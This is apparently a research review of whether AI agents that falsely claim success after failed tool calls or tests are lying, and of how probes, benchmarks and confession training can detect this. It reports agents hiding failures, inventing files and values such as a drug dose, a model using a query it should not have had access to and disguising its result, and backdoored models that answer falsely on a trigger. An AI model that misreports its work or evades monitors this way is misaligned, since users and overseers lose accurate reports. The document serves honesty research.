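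A useful signal can disappear during training even when it isn't a training target, as token entropy did in Hathidara's offline experiments. Average entropy on ALFWorld fell from 0.145 to 0.025 as the model became more certain of its wording. On TextWorld and WebShop, entropy ended up ranking failing steps above successful ones.

The risk that training makes a probe unreliable also depends on how training uses the probe. In probe-targeted fine-tuning, the model learns to write fixed numbers that the probe supplied, so nothing rewards it for changing the activations that the probe reads. If the reward instead came from running the probe on the model during training, the model could earn it by moving its activations along the probe's direction without becoming more likely to succeed. When Sanyal and colleagues steered activations along the probe's direction, the probe's prediction rose sharply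 and accuracy didn't change.

Even a probe that stays accurate becomes less useful as a check on a model trained to copy it. If the probe gives a failed run a 90% chance of success, the model may have learned to state 90% for runs of that kind, so agreement between the two would add little evidence that the run succeeded. A developer who also wants an independent monitor could train a second probe on different runs, keep it out of the model's training, and refit it on the final model with new outcomes.

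## Experiments in which the agent has seen that it failed

Researchers can show an agent that it failed, for example with an error message from a tool, and then check what it tells the user. If the agent still claims success, an honest mistake is a less likely explanation.

### Replies to a visible failure

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks for *Failure-Transparent Agents* in which a tool had already failed. Each task gave the model a request and a fixed record of the failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. The model couldn't call the tool again, so the experiment tests only what the model reports. A reply counted as a false success if it claimed, without evidence, that the action or task had succeeded. Human annotators scored 3,600 replies from six models.

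When the instructions asked only for an accurate and helpful reply, 22.8% of the replies were false successes. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the request forced a choice and near zero when the request was neutral, urgent or included an expected answer. Requests that pressed the model to conceal the failure also produced many false successes. Each of these five kinds of request made up a fifth of the tasks, and the three models averaged 28.5%, so the rate for concealment requests could have been as high as 57% (5 × 28.5 − 85 = 57.5).

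A forced choice leaves little room for an honest reply, and a user who asks for a failure to be concealed already knows that something may have gone wrong. Neither situation is much like one where a coding agent tells its user that the tests pass. Each task also came with only one kind of request, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. *DecepEval* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing a neutral version of each of its 1,532 cases with one that includes an inducement to deceive. The inducements increased deception in nine models, including those that rarely deceived without them.

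Zhu and colleagues also tried two stricter instructions on the same tasks. The first required the model to disclose the limitation and not to claim anything it hadn't observed. The second, which they call an evidence contract, required the model to fill in fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the false-success rates.

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Told to disclose | Evidence contract |
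|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8% under the contract, so the models weren't avoiding false claims by refusing to help. But the tool failed in every task, so the study can't show how often the contract would make a model doubt a real success. Annotators could also recognise the contract from its format.

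The contract is a demanding baseline for any probe. The models and the failed records were the same under all three instructions, so models that claimed success under the ordinary instruction could identify the failure when the format required it. A probe that recovered the failure from their activations would add little to what they already write under the contract.

### Failures that the tool doesn't announce

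Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had models call a tool to look up values, such as account balances, in fictional company systems. The tool always returned something unusable. They call a reply dishonest if it states a value that the tool's output can't support, or if it declines and blames a policy or limit that doesn't exist. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 queries.

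The dishonest share was 10.2% with a neutral prompt, 14.1% with a prompt telling the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 24.7% with the prompt that ships with CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. The share depended much more on the kind of failure than on the prompt.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
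| A corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An out-of-date value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off early | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A time-out error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The model almost always reported the failure when the tool returned an error status. The other six kinds of output had a status of "ok", so the model had to infer that the value was unusable. Some of the replies labelled dishonest look more like careless reading than concealment. For example, a reply that repeats a corrupted value ("The current balance is #Zx!!") counts as a fabrication, although any user would see that something was wrong with it.

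*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern across six models and 1,920 trials. Agents recognised the problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems that didn't exist in 26.8% of cases, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion. An agent can therefore have a failure in its context without recognising it.

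Sethi and colleagues then told the models to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool's value was unusable. The share of dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. Telling the models to check the tool's output, without naming a failed status, lowered the share only to 6.5%. They conclude that the models mainly lacked a permitted alternative to answering.

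The status line can also help detect fabrication. When a model wrote FAILED, the rest of its reply was honest in at least 99.7% of cases, but 46% to 49% of replies that omitted the line contained a fabrication. No tool worked in the study, so it doesn't measure how often a model would write FAILED when a tool had returned a good value. The judge came from the same model family as the main model, and one person checked its judgments on 30 replies.

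### Agents that hide failed steps

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models as agents that could take several steps before replying. The 200 tasks were impossible to complete as requested, because a tool was broken or missing, or a file was unreadable, irrelevant or nonexistent. The user never encouraged the agent to lie. GPT-5 judged whether each model disclosed the problem.

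When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of runs on average. On tasks that asked for a download but provided no download tool, they didn't report the failure in 72.1% of runs, and in 22.3% they wrote a fake version of the file. When the requested file didn't exist online, they wrote a fake file in 45.0% of runs. These counts are lenient, since an agent passed if its reply or the file hinted that the content was synthetic.

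The logs show that some agents had noticed the problem. One agent's program, searching for a drug's dose, printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then chose a specific number and gave a plausible explanation for it. This is better evidence that the agent knew the value was missing than an error message alone, because its own program had printed that result.

Many of the reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, like the forced choices in the visible-failure benchmark. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of replies that hid the failure fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling agents to report problems and not to guess lowered the share from 64–83% to 25–50%. These instructions helped much less than the contract and the status line did on single replies, but the studies used different models and tasks, and Guo and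 colleagues didn't test a required status field.

### Problems named in the reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can also show that it noticed a problem. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs in which a coding agent writes in its reasoning that there is a conflict, then takes an action that doesn't resolve it. In one task, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, knowing that nothing influences the variable U. Its algorithm returned two links pointing into U. The agent wrote that this "contradicts the constraint that U has no parents" but reversed the links without asking why the algorithm had produced them, and the run failed.

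Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 runs by a Qwen3.5 agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and flag those with this pattern. Of the 16 flagged runs, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 others (46%). Sonnet's prompt included examples from three of the flagged runs. Excluding those three, 12 of the 13 flagged runs failed.

Counting words such as "however", "wait" and "contradicts" predicted failure about as well as the judge did. Runs with more of these words than the median failed 90% of the time, and the rest failed 39% of the time. As yes-or-no predictors of failure, the judge's flag has an AUROC of 0.74 and the word count has an AUROC of 0.78. When each method had to select 16 runs, 15 of the judge's and 14 of the word count's failed. On 43 runs by a Gemma model, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be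 chance (p = 0.31).

No human checked whether the flagged passages met the definition. The study recorded whether each run failed but not whether the closing message mentioned the conflict, so it doesn't show how often agents hide a problem they have named. The reasoning in these runs is already readable, so a probe would be most useful on the failures the judge missed, which were nearly half of all failures.

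### Deception probes

Unlike the correctness probes in earlier sections, deception probes try to detect when a model is saying something it represents as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a widely used linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is trained on a model's activations as the model processes factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, after which the probe caught 73.2%.

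They then compared models prompted to lie with models fine-tuned to lie. Each of the 13 fine-tuned models hid something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and its written reasoning showed that it held the belief. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones, which is close to guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but its threshold barely separated them.

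Cooney and colleagues' own probe asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Its accuracy fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the experiment favoured it by including only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. On this evidence, activations add little when the reasoning is readable, though they might matter more when the reasoning omits the problem.

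This decline on trained lies matters for agents because nobody tells an agent to lie in its closing message, so any habit of overclaiming comes from training. Results on single answers can also make deception look simpler than it is. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, distinguished deceptive from honest arguments with over 90% accuracy at best, but found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode this difference. A probe based on one of them may miss lies that depend on the others.

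*Telling FIBS* (2026) applies probes during agent runs. The researchers told some agents to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's request, and after every tool call they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probes detected side-task actions better as the training set grew. An agent with a hidden side task has more to hide than one whose test run crashed, and the labels mark hidden actions rather than false claims of success. The same method would also work at the end of a run, with a question about whether the task succeeded.

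### Probing transcripts of false reports

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closest to probing false reports. They put agents under pressure in 477 versions of tasks from AppWorld, for example by corrupting a file or sending a notice from someone in authority. One task asked the agent to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got a higher task-completion score.

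A judge model compared each report with the record of the run. The share of deceptive runs ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict the judge's labels. On 332 Gemini runs, the probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with false claims when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Detection was measured per run and false alarms per turn, so more than 2% of honest runs could contain at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold.

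Gemini's activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations instead. The probe can therefore show only what a reader could infer from the transcript, not whether Gemini's own activations indicated that the claim was false. The study also didn't compare the probe with a text classifier.

The judge labelled a report as concealment or evasion only if the agent already knew about the problem, but labelled it a false claim if it merely contradicted the record. Of the 39 runs labelled deceptive in the probe's test, 37 were false claims. Some of those agents may have believed their claims, so a high AUROC on this label isn't evidence that the probe detects knowing misreports.

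### Developers' interpretability checks

Developers can examine their own models' activations, including in models that outsiders can't probe. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several methods for doing this. One is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that researchers label by what activates them.

The most relevant published result concerns misbehaviour that a model covered up. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a newsletter by akulakov about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that features labelled "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion" were active during several incidents while the written reasoning looked clean. In one incident, the model obtained an answer through a query it shouldn't have had access to, then deliberately widened the confidence interval it submitted so that the result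 would look plausible. But the newsletter quotes the model's reasoning in that case as "tight but not implausibly tight", so the strategy was visible in the written reasoning. The account is second-hand, and these incidents involved hidden actions, not false claims to have completed a task.

Anthropic also tested how much its interpretability tools add to a transcript, in an experiment described on its Alignment Science Blog. An agent used the tools' output to judge whether some aspect of a prompt had caused a behaviour. The output nearly always described both the aspect and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both already. The output almost never stated whether the aspect had caused the behaviour. A feature labelled "concealment" has the same weakness, because it may be active when a model merely processes text about hiding something.

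### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described training a model to write a separate confession after its answer, saying where it had fallen short of its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so the model gains nothing by defending its answer there. Cooney and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could use reinforcement learning to train a model to admit a lie when asked whether it lied.

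Unlike a probe's output, a confession is text written by the model, which can reread its transcript first. An agent that confesses to skipping a test might have represented the omission internally when it claimed success, or it might have noticed the omission only on rereading. To tell which, researchers would have to record the agent's activations during the original claim.

### The experiment that is still missing

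No published study seems to have probed an agent's activations while it wrote a false claim about a failure in its context. The visible-failure benchmark includes open models, so researchers could run it and save the models' activations. Honest and false replies to the same task follow the same prompt, so activations at the end of the prompt are identical and cannot distinguish them. A probe trained on activations from the replies could succeed just by recognising words such as "completed".

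A better design would train the probe on matched records in which the same tool either worked or failed, and apply it at the words where a model claims success after a failure. If the probe indicated failure there, the model's activations contained that information when it made the claim. If it indicated success, the model had probably misread the record or lost track of it. The unannounced failures in Sethi and colleagues' study would be the most informative cases, because the text contains no error status and the model must work out that the value is unusable. They also ran their tests on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, whose activations researchers can read. The probe would have to outperform the status line, which gets a model to report most of these failures without access to its activations.

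## Whether the gap amounts to dishonesty

An agent that reports success on a failed task has said something false, but it hasn't necessarily lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard philosophical definition, in which a speaker lies by stating something it believes to be false, with the intent that the hearer accept it as true. Suppose a probe gives an agent's run a 10% chance of success and the agent's closing message announces success. This gap amounts to a lie only if the agent in some sense believes the probe's estimate, the process that writes the message can draw on that estimate, and the message departs from it in order to mislead.

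### How MASK identifies a lie

Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model with more factual knowledge makes fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a settled fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a task, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false claim would serve some purpose. The model also gets neutral questions about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no.

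A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues take them as the model's belief and count a contradicting reply under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, the researchers record that the model has no belief on the matter and so can't lie about it.

Among the ten models with a listed rate, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe current ones.

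Ren and colleagues didn't test for intent. They treat it as part of their scenarios, in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone. After GPT-4o replied, they asked it whether it had lied, wording the question to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases scored as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This is good evidence that the model could recognise its false statements as false, but weaker evidence of intent, because a model might recognise a falsehood on a second look without having aimed to mislead anyone when it wrote it.

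In MASK, a model's belief is what it writes when nothing pushes it towards another answer. Using a probe's output as the belief instead changes the verdicts about honesty. Suppose a coding agent reports success in its closing message, but its patch fails the hidden tests. A researcher then makes several copies of the finished run and asks neutrally in each one whether the task succeeded.

| Neutral answers | Probe's estimate of success | Verdict if the neutral answers are the belief | Verdict if the probe's output is the belief |
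|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" every time | 10% | Honest mistake | Possible lie |
| "No" every time | 10% | Possible lie | Possible lie |
| "No" every time | 90% | Possible lie | Honest mistake |
| Mixed | 10% | No belief, so no lie | Possible lie |

An agent that answers "yes" every time gives the same answer whether or not anything is at stake. The agent's message looks like a lie next to the probe's 10% only because the probe learned from graded outcomes and so predicts them better than the agent's answers do. If that were enough to make the message a lie, every mistake would count as a lie given a good enough probe.

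### Whether a decodable signal is a belief

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) takes the strong performance of probes to suggest that models inherently have self-knowledge that better methods could extract. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) dispute this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B and classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. When they negated the statements, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. One would expect a score below chance from a probe that mostly ignores the "not". Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

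They also tried contrast-consistent search, a label-free method from Burns and colleagues, on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. Accuracy was 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers tested, the probes had just learned which sentence contained the negation.

These failures come from particular probes, not from language models in general. Training probes on both affirmative and negated statements largely fixes the problem, and *The Geometry of Truth* traces truth representations to a small group of activations that affect the model's output. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer. Researchers can label only claims whose truth is settled, and for those claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. Similarly, success on a benchmark coincides with having an easy task or a log without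 error messages.

They use a story to illustrate another problem. Someone earns money by forecasting share prices, relying entirely on an uncle whose predictions are always wrong. The forecaster reverses each prediction and does very well. The forecasts come entirely from the uncle's information, but they aren't his beliefs, because the uncle still buys the shares he expects to rise. A probe is in the same position as the forecaster. It might learn that long reasoning usually precedes failure and score a run accordingly, although nothing in the network treats long reasoning as a sign of failure.

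In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree:

- accuracy, which means that the decoded values are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs;
- coherence, which means that they respect logic and don't change when someone rewords the claim;
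- uniformity, which means that one way of decoding works across subjects;
- use, which means that the model relies on the representation when it decides what to output.

Researchers have tested success probes mainly for accuracy, and often on the wrong questions. Judging dishonesty requires runs in which the agent saw evidence of the outcome, but most coding benchmarks decide the label with hidden tests. A coherent probe would give "the refund went through" and "the refund did not go through" probabilities that add up to about 1, and would rate "the tests pass and the file exists" no higher than either claim alone. Uniformity across domains is doubtful, because the probes of Campos and colleagues lost their advantage on a new benchmark, and the direction Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found using trivia questions performed near chance on word problems.

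Herrmann and Levinstein test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after a researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. This would be evidence that the model was relying on the representation. Steering along the direction of Sanyal and colleagues' probe left accuracy unchanged, so by this test there is no sign that the model uses that direction to solve problems.

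Whether an agent uses an internal representation is also hard to test when the agent may be dishonest, which is the case that matters most here. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, although the two would behave differently. Strengthening an internal representation of failure should make an honest agent admit failure more often, but it might make a dishonest one give more careful excuses. An experimenter who looked only for admissions would then wrongly conclude that the dishonest agent didn't use the representation.

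A probe's usefulness for detecting lies also depends on its training labels. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025) describes probes trained on general true and false statements and applied to a model's own answers. These probes seemed to track the model's judgement of an answer, which can differ from the facts, and their output predicted whether the model would retract it. A statement is a lie only if it conflicts with the speaker's own judgement, so such a probe is more relevant than one trained on whether tasks succeeded. For an agent, researchers could train a probe on its neutral answers about its own runs and see whether the output still indicates failure when the agent claims success.

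### Whether the report can draw on the signal

A person can't lie about information that never reaches the part of the mind that produces speech. Researchers have recently tried to measure which of a model's representations can affect the text it writes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed how a small change to the activations at each layer affects the chance that the model writes that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get one direction per word at each layer. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

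To test whether a concept has to be in the J-space for the model to report it, the researchers split the concept's activation pattern into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside held only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they tried to swap in a different item. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, at the same magnitude, did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

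Most of what a model represents about a concept may have almost no effect on what the model says about that concept. A probe can read any direction in the activations, so it could get its score from information that the model cannot put into words. This would produce a gap between the probe's results and the model's reports without any concealment.

Whether information enters the J-space can depend on what the model is asked. In another experiment, the model read a passage and predicted the next word, using the past tense where the passage called for it, but the word "past" never appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model read the same passage. An agent writing a routine summary might likewise have evidence of failure that enters the J-space only when someone asks about failure. This could partly explain why models admit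 failure so much more often when they must fill in a status field than when they are given an open request for a report.

The J-space is partly reportable by construction, since the researchers defined it by its effects on output. The experiments also used concepts with one-word names, and there may be no single word for the chance that a patch will fail hidden tests. But in one example the model noticed a bug in code it was reading, so at least some awareness of faults is reportable. A direct test would split a success probe's direction in the same way and measure how much each part contributes to the probe's AUROC.

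Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well models report on their own activations. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Models therefore normally fail to report an internal state even when they could in principle do so, and an omission from an agent's report is weak evidence that the agent is hiding something. Injected patterns are also unlike the activations that arise in ordinary work, so models could report naturally occurring signs of failure more or less often than this.

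Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, does not rely on the model reading its own earlier output, and draws on an internal representation of the state instead of turning the state directly into words. An agent that rereads its log, finds an error message and then states 20% confidence does not meet the third condition. Its report may still be honest and useful, because the evidence of failure is in the log and the agent can report it honestly without introspection.

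Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in these exercises, and versions trained not to refuse did better. Training after the base model is complete can thus suppress a model's reports of states it can describe.

### Failed readout, indifference and the aim to mislead

Miao and Ungar's readout account is that the model's activations hold an estimate of accuracy that the text-generating process fails to use. They also write that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. That claim is in tension with the readout account under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, since a representation that the model doesn't use is a poor candidate for a belief. If the readout account is right, the gap is a processing failure rather than a lie, but the account is based on nearly orthogonal directions, which are weak evidence for it.

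DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, attributes models' unfounded confidence to training. People who rate replies tend to prefer full, confident answers and to mark down "I don't know", so training on their ratings favours confident wording whether or not the model has grounds for it. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. On this view, a language model is indifferent to truth and has no intention to deceive. One of DeVilling's examples is a model that gives the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then apologises when the user points out that it has none. The apology doesn't show that the model already knew this, because the user had just told it.

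The argument explains the tone of closing messages well, but ratings can't be the whole cause. Miao and Ungar found poorly calibrated confidence in base models, which had not been trained on ratings. Instruction tuning does seem to make calibration worse. The average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B was between 45% and 52% on four question sets as a base model, and 88% after instruction tuning. The indifference is also incomplete, since in many studies stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance.

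DeVilling also separates calibration from candour. A model might internally assign 70% confidence to each of 50 answers, get 35 right, and still phrase every one as "The answer is X". It would be perfectly calibrated on those answers, but readers who believed them all would be wrong 30% of the time. Most agents' closing messages contain no confidence figure, so even a perfect internal estimate would help the user only if it changed the wording.

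In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), Asad, Obadinma and colleagues avoid the question of inner belief by defining deception through behaviour. A response is deceptive if it systematically misleads in service of some objective other than informing the user. A judge model applies this definition to the question, the written reasoning and the answer. Its instructions exclude ordinary errors, and it marks a response as not deceptive when it finds too little evidence. Anyone with the text can apply the test, but a model whose reasoning never mentions the problem will pass it, whatever its activations contain.

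Asad and colleagues also asked models two questions about each answer. Belief is how likely the answer is to be correct, and commitment is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. The gap is

Γ = c − b

where c is commitment and b is belief, both between 0 and 1. An agent that rates its claim 0.15 for truth and 0.75 for defensibility has a gap of 0.60. Instructions to give a false answer lowered belief much more than commitment. In paired comparisons, human readers chose the deceptive answer with the higher commitment as the one they would be more likely to follow 78% of the time.

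Low reported belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. Reported belief stayed low when the same model rated the answer in a fresh conversation, without the instruction that had produced it. The model could put its doubt about these answers into text, because it did so when asked, so a failure to express internal doubt can't explain the gap between its two statements. This result also complicates the measurements in other studies, since a prompt that only asks "how confident are you?" may get a mixture of belief and commitment to the answer.

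Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers, although they had answered at least 90% of untriggered questions correctly. A monitor that relied on reported belief would miss these false answers, while MASK's method would take the untriggered answers as the belief and count the false ones as lies. Neither method shows an aim to mislead, since the trigger had nothing to do with any listener.

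### A failure signal with no trace in the text

Researchers most often report cases in which an agent claims success in its closing message and never mentions a problem in its reasoning, but a probe predicts failure from its activations. These cases are the weakest evidence of dishonesty. The probe may be detecting how hard the task is. Even if it detects something about the particular run, that information may lie outside the part of the activations that influences the text. The behavioural test of Asad and colleagues would not classify the agent as dishonest, for lack of evidence.

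Asking the agent a neutral question about whether the task succeeded, in copies of the run, could change this assessment. If it consistently answers "no" when nothing depends on the answer, it had access to information about the failure when it wrote the message, or at least could work it out from the same log. If it answers "yes", the report was a mistake. Evidence about whether the agent uses this information would strengthen either reading. For example, an agent might run extra checks only when the probe indicates failure, but leave the doubt out of its message. Its behaviour would then depend on something its report omits.

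### A failed test and a report of success

If an agent writes in its reasoning that a test failed, then tells the user that everything works, neither a probe nor introspection is needed to show that it had access to the failure, because the failure is in the text. A real example is the program in the study by Guo, Liu and colleagues that printed "Dose found: None" before the agent supplied a dose.

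The agent may nevertheless believe its report. It may have judged the test faulty or irrelevant, or it may no longer be taking the failure into account thousands of tokens later. Reasoning that gives a reason to dismiss the test, together with a neutral "yes", would point to error. A plan to leave out the failure would point to dishonesty, as would effort to make the claim look true. The agent with the unreadable return label gave a text file the label's name and reported that file as the label. An honest mistake doesn't require that work.

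The agent could also mislead without stating anything false, by writing "I implemented the parser and ran the test suite" and leaving out the result. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive through misleading statements that aren't false. A probe that detects only false sentences would miss this kind of deception. MASK also excludes omissions, so it wouldn't count the file reviewers in Smyth and colleagues' study who stayed silent about unread files as lying, even though their readers were no better informed than if they had lied.

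### A report that follows the incentive

The third agent's report changes with the stakes while its internal signal stays the same. After a failed run, it might state 25% confidence when the question is neutral and 90% when the prompt mentions that the team will ship only if the agent approves the work, while the probe gives 20% both times. This case has the same structure as MASK, with a probe added, and would be the strongest evidence of dishonesty among the three.

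The probe has to read tokens that come after the incentive. Otherwise it will give the same score under every incentive, even if the incentive changes the model's assessment. The incentive also mustn't give the model new information. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, because such a prompt might change the model's belief instead of creating pressure to misstate it.

A shift in the report could still come from a habit of matching the tone of the request. The prompt may also leave little room for an honest answer, as the forced choices did in Zhu and colleagues' tasks, in which case the shift needn't reflect any aim.

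Reversing the incentive could help distinguish a habit from an aim. A researcher could reward one group of agents for approving work and another for reporting faults. A habit of confident, agreeable wording would produce claims of success in both groups, or at least no invented faults. An agent whose reports serve its reward would understate its confidence in the work when rewarded for reporting faults. Another test would vary whether the listener can check the agent's claims. Advani found a low rate of false claims in telecom, which may reflect the listener's ability to check. If the same agent on the same run claimed success only to listeners who couldn't check, while its neutral answers and activations indicated failure throughout, error would be a very implausible explanation.

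Activations may also contain direct evidence of an intent to deceive. In a model trained to write malicious code, the J-space contained the words "secretly" and "trick". If such words appeared while an agent wrote its closing message, they would be stronger evidence of dishonesty than a low internal estimate of the probability of success, which is compatible with an honest mistake. But like the features labelled "concealment", they might also appear when a model is only reading about trickery.

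### What each diagnosis implies for the remedy

If the agent fails to read out a signal it has, a developer can display the probe's estimate beside the report or train the model to state it. Neither fix requires changing the agent's aims. The July 2026 experiments suggest another approach. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the new representations from the J-space. Training an agent to answer "did this succeed?" midway through its work might improve its closing messages in the same way, although nobody seems to have tried it.

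If the agent is indifferent to whether its report is true, a better readout won't help much, because training still rewards a confident message. DeVilling proposes that raters penalise unsupported claims and reward an appropriate "I don't know". For agents, developers could grade whether the closing message matches the outcome, as well as grading the work.

If the agent misreports to get something, any training signal it can influence becomes risky, including a reward based on a probe's output. A reward for confessions is also risky because it may teach the model to write plausible ones. The developer would need to remove the incentive, keep at least one probe out of training and check outcomes independently. In MASK, instructions to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B but left many lies in place.

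Misdiagnosing the gap does harm in both directions. A developer who mistakes a probe that detects task difficulty for one that detects lying will punish agents for attempting hard tasks, and the agents may learn to decline them. A developer who treats a strategic misreport as poor calibration may lower the agent's average confidence until it matches the agent's success rate, while the agent keeps falsely claiming success on tasks nobody checks.
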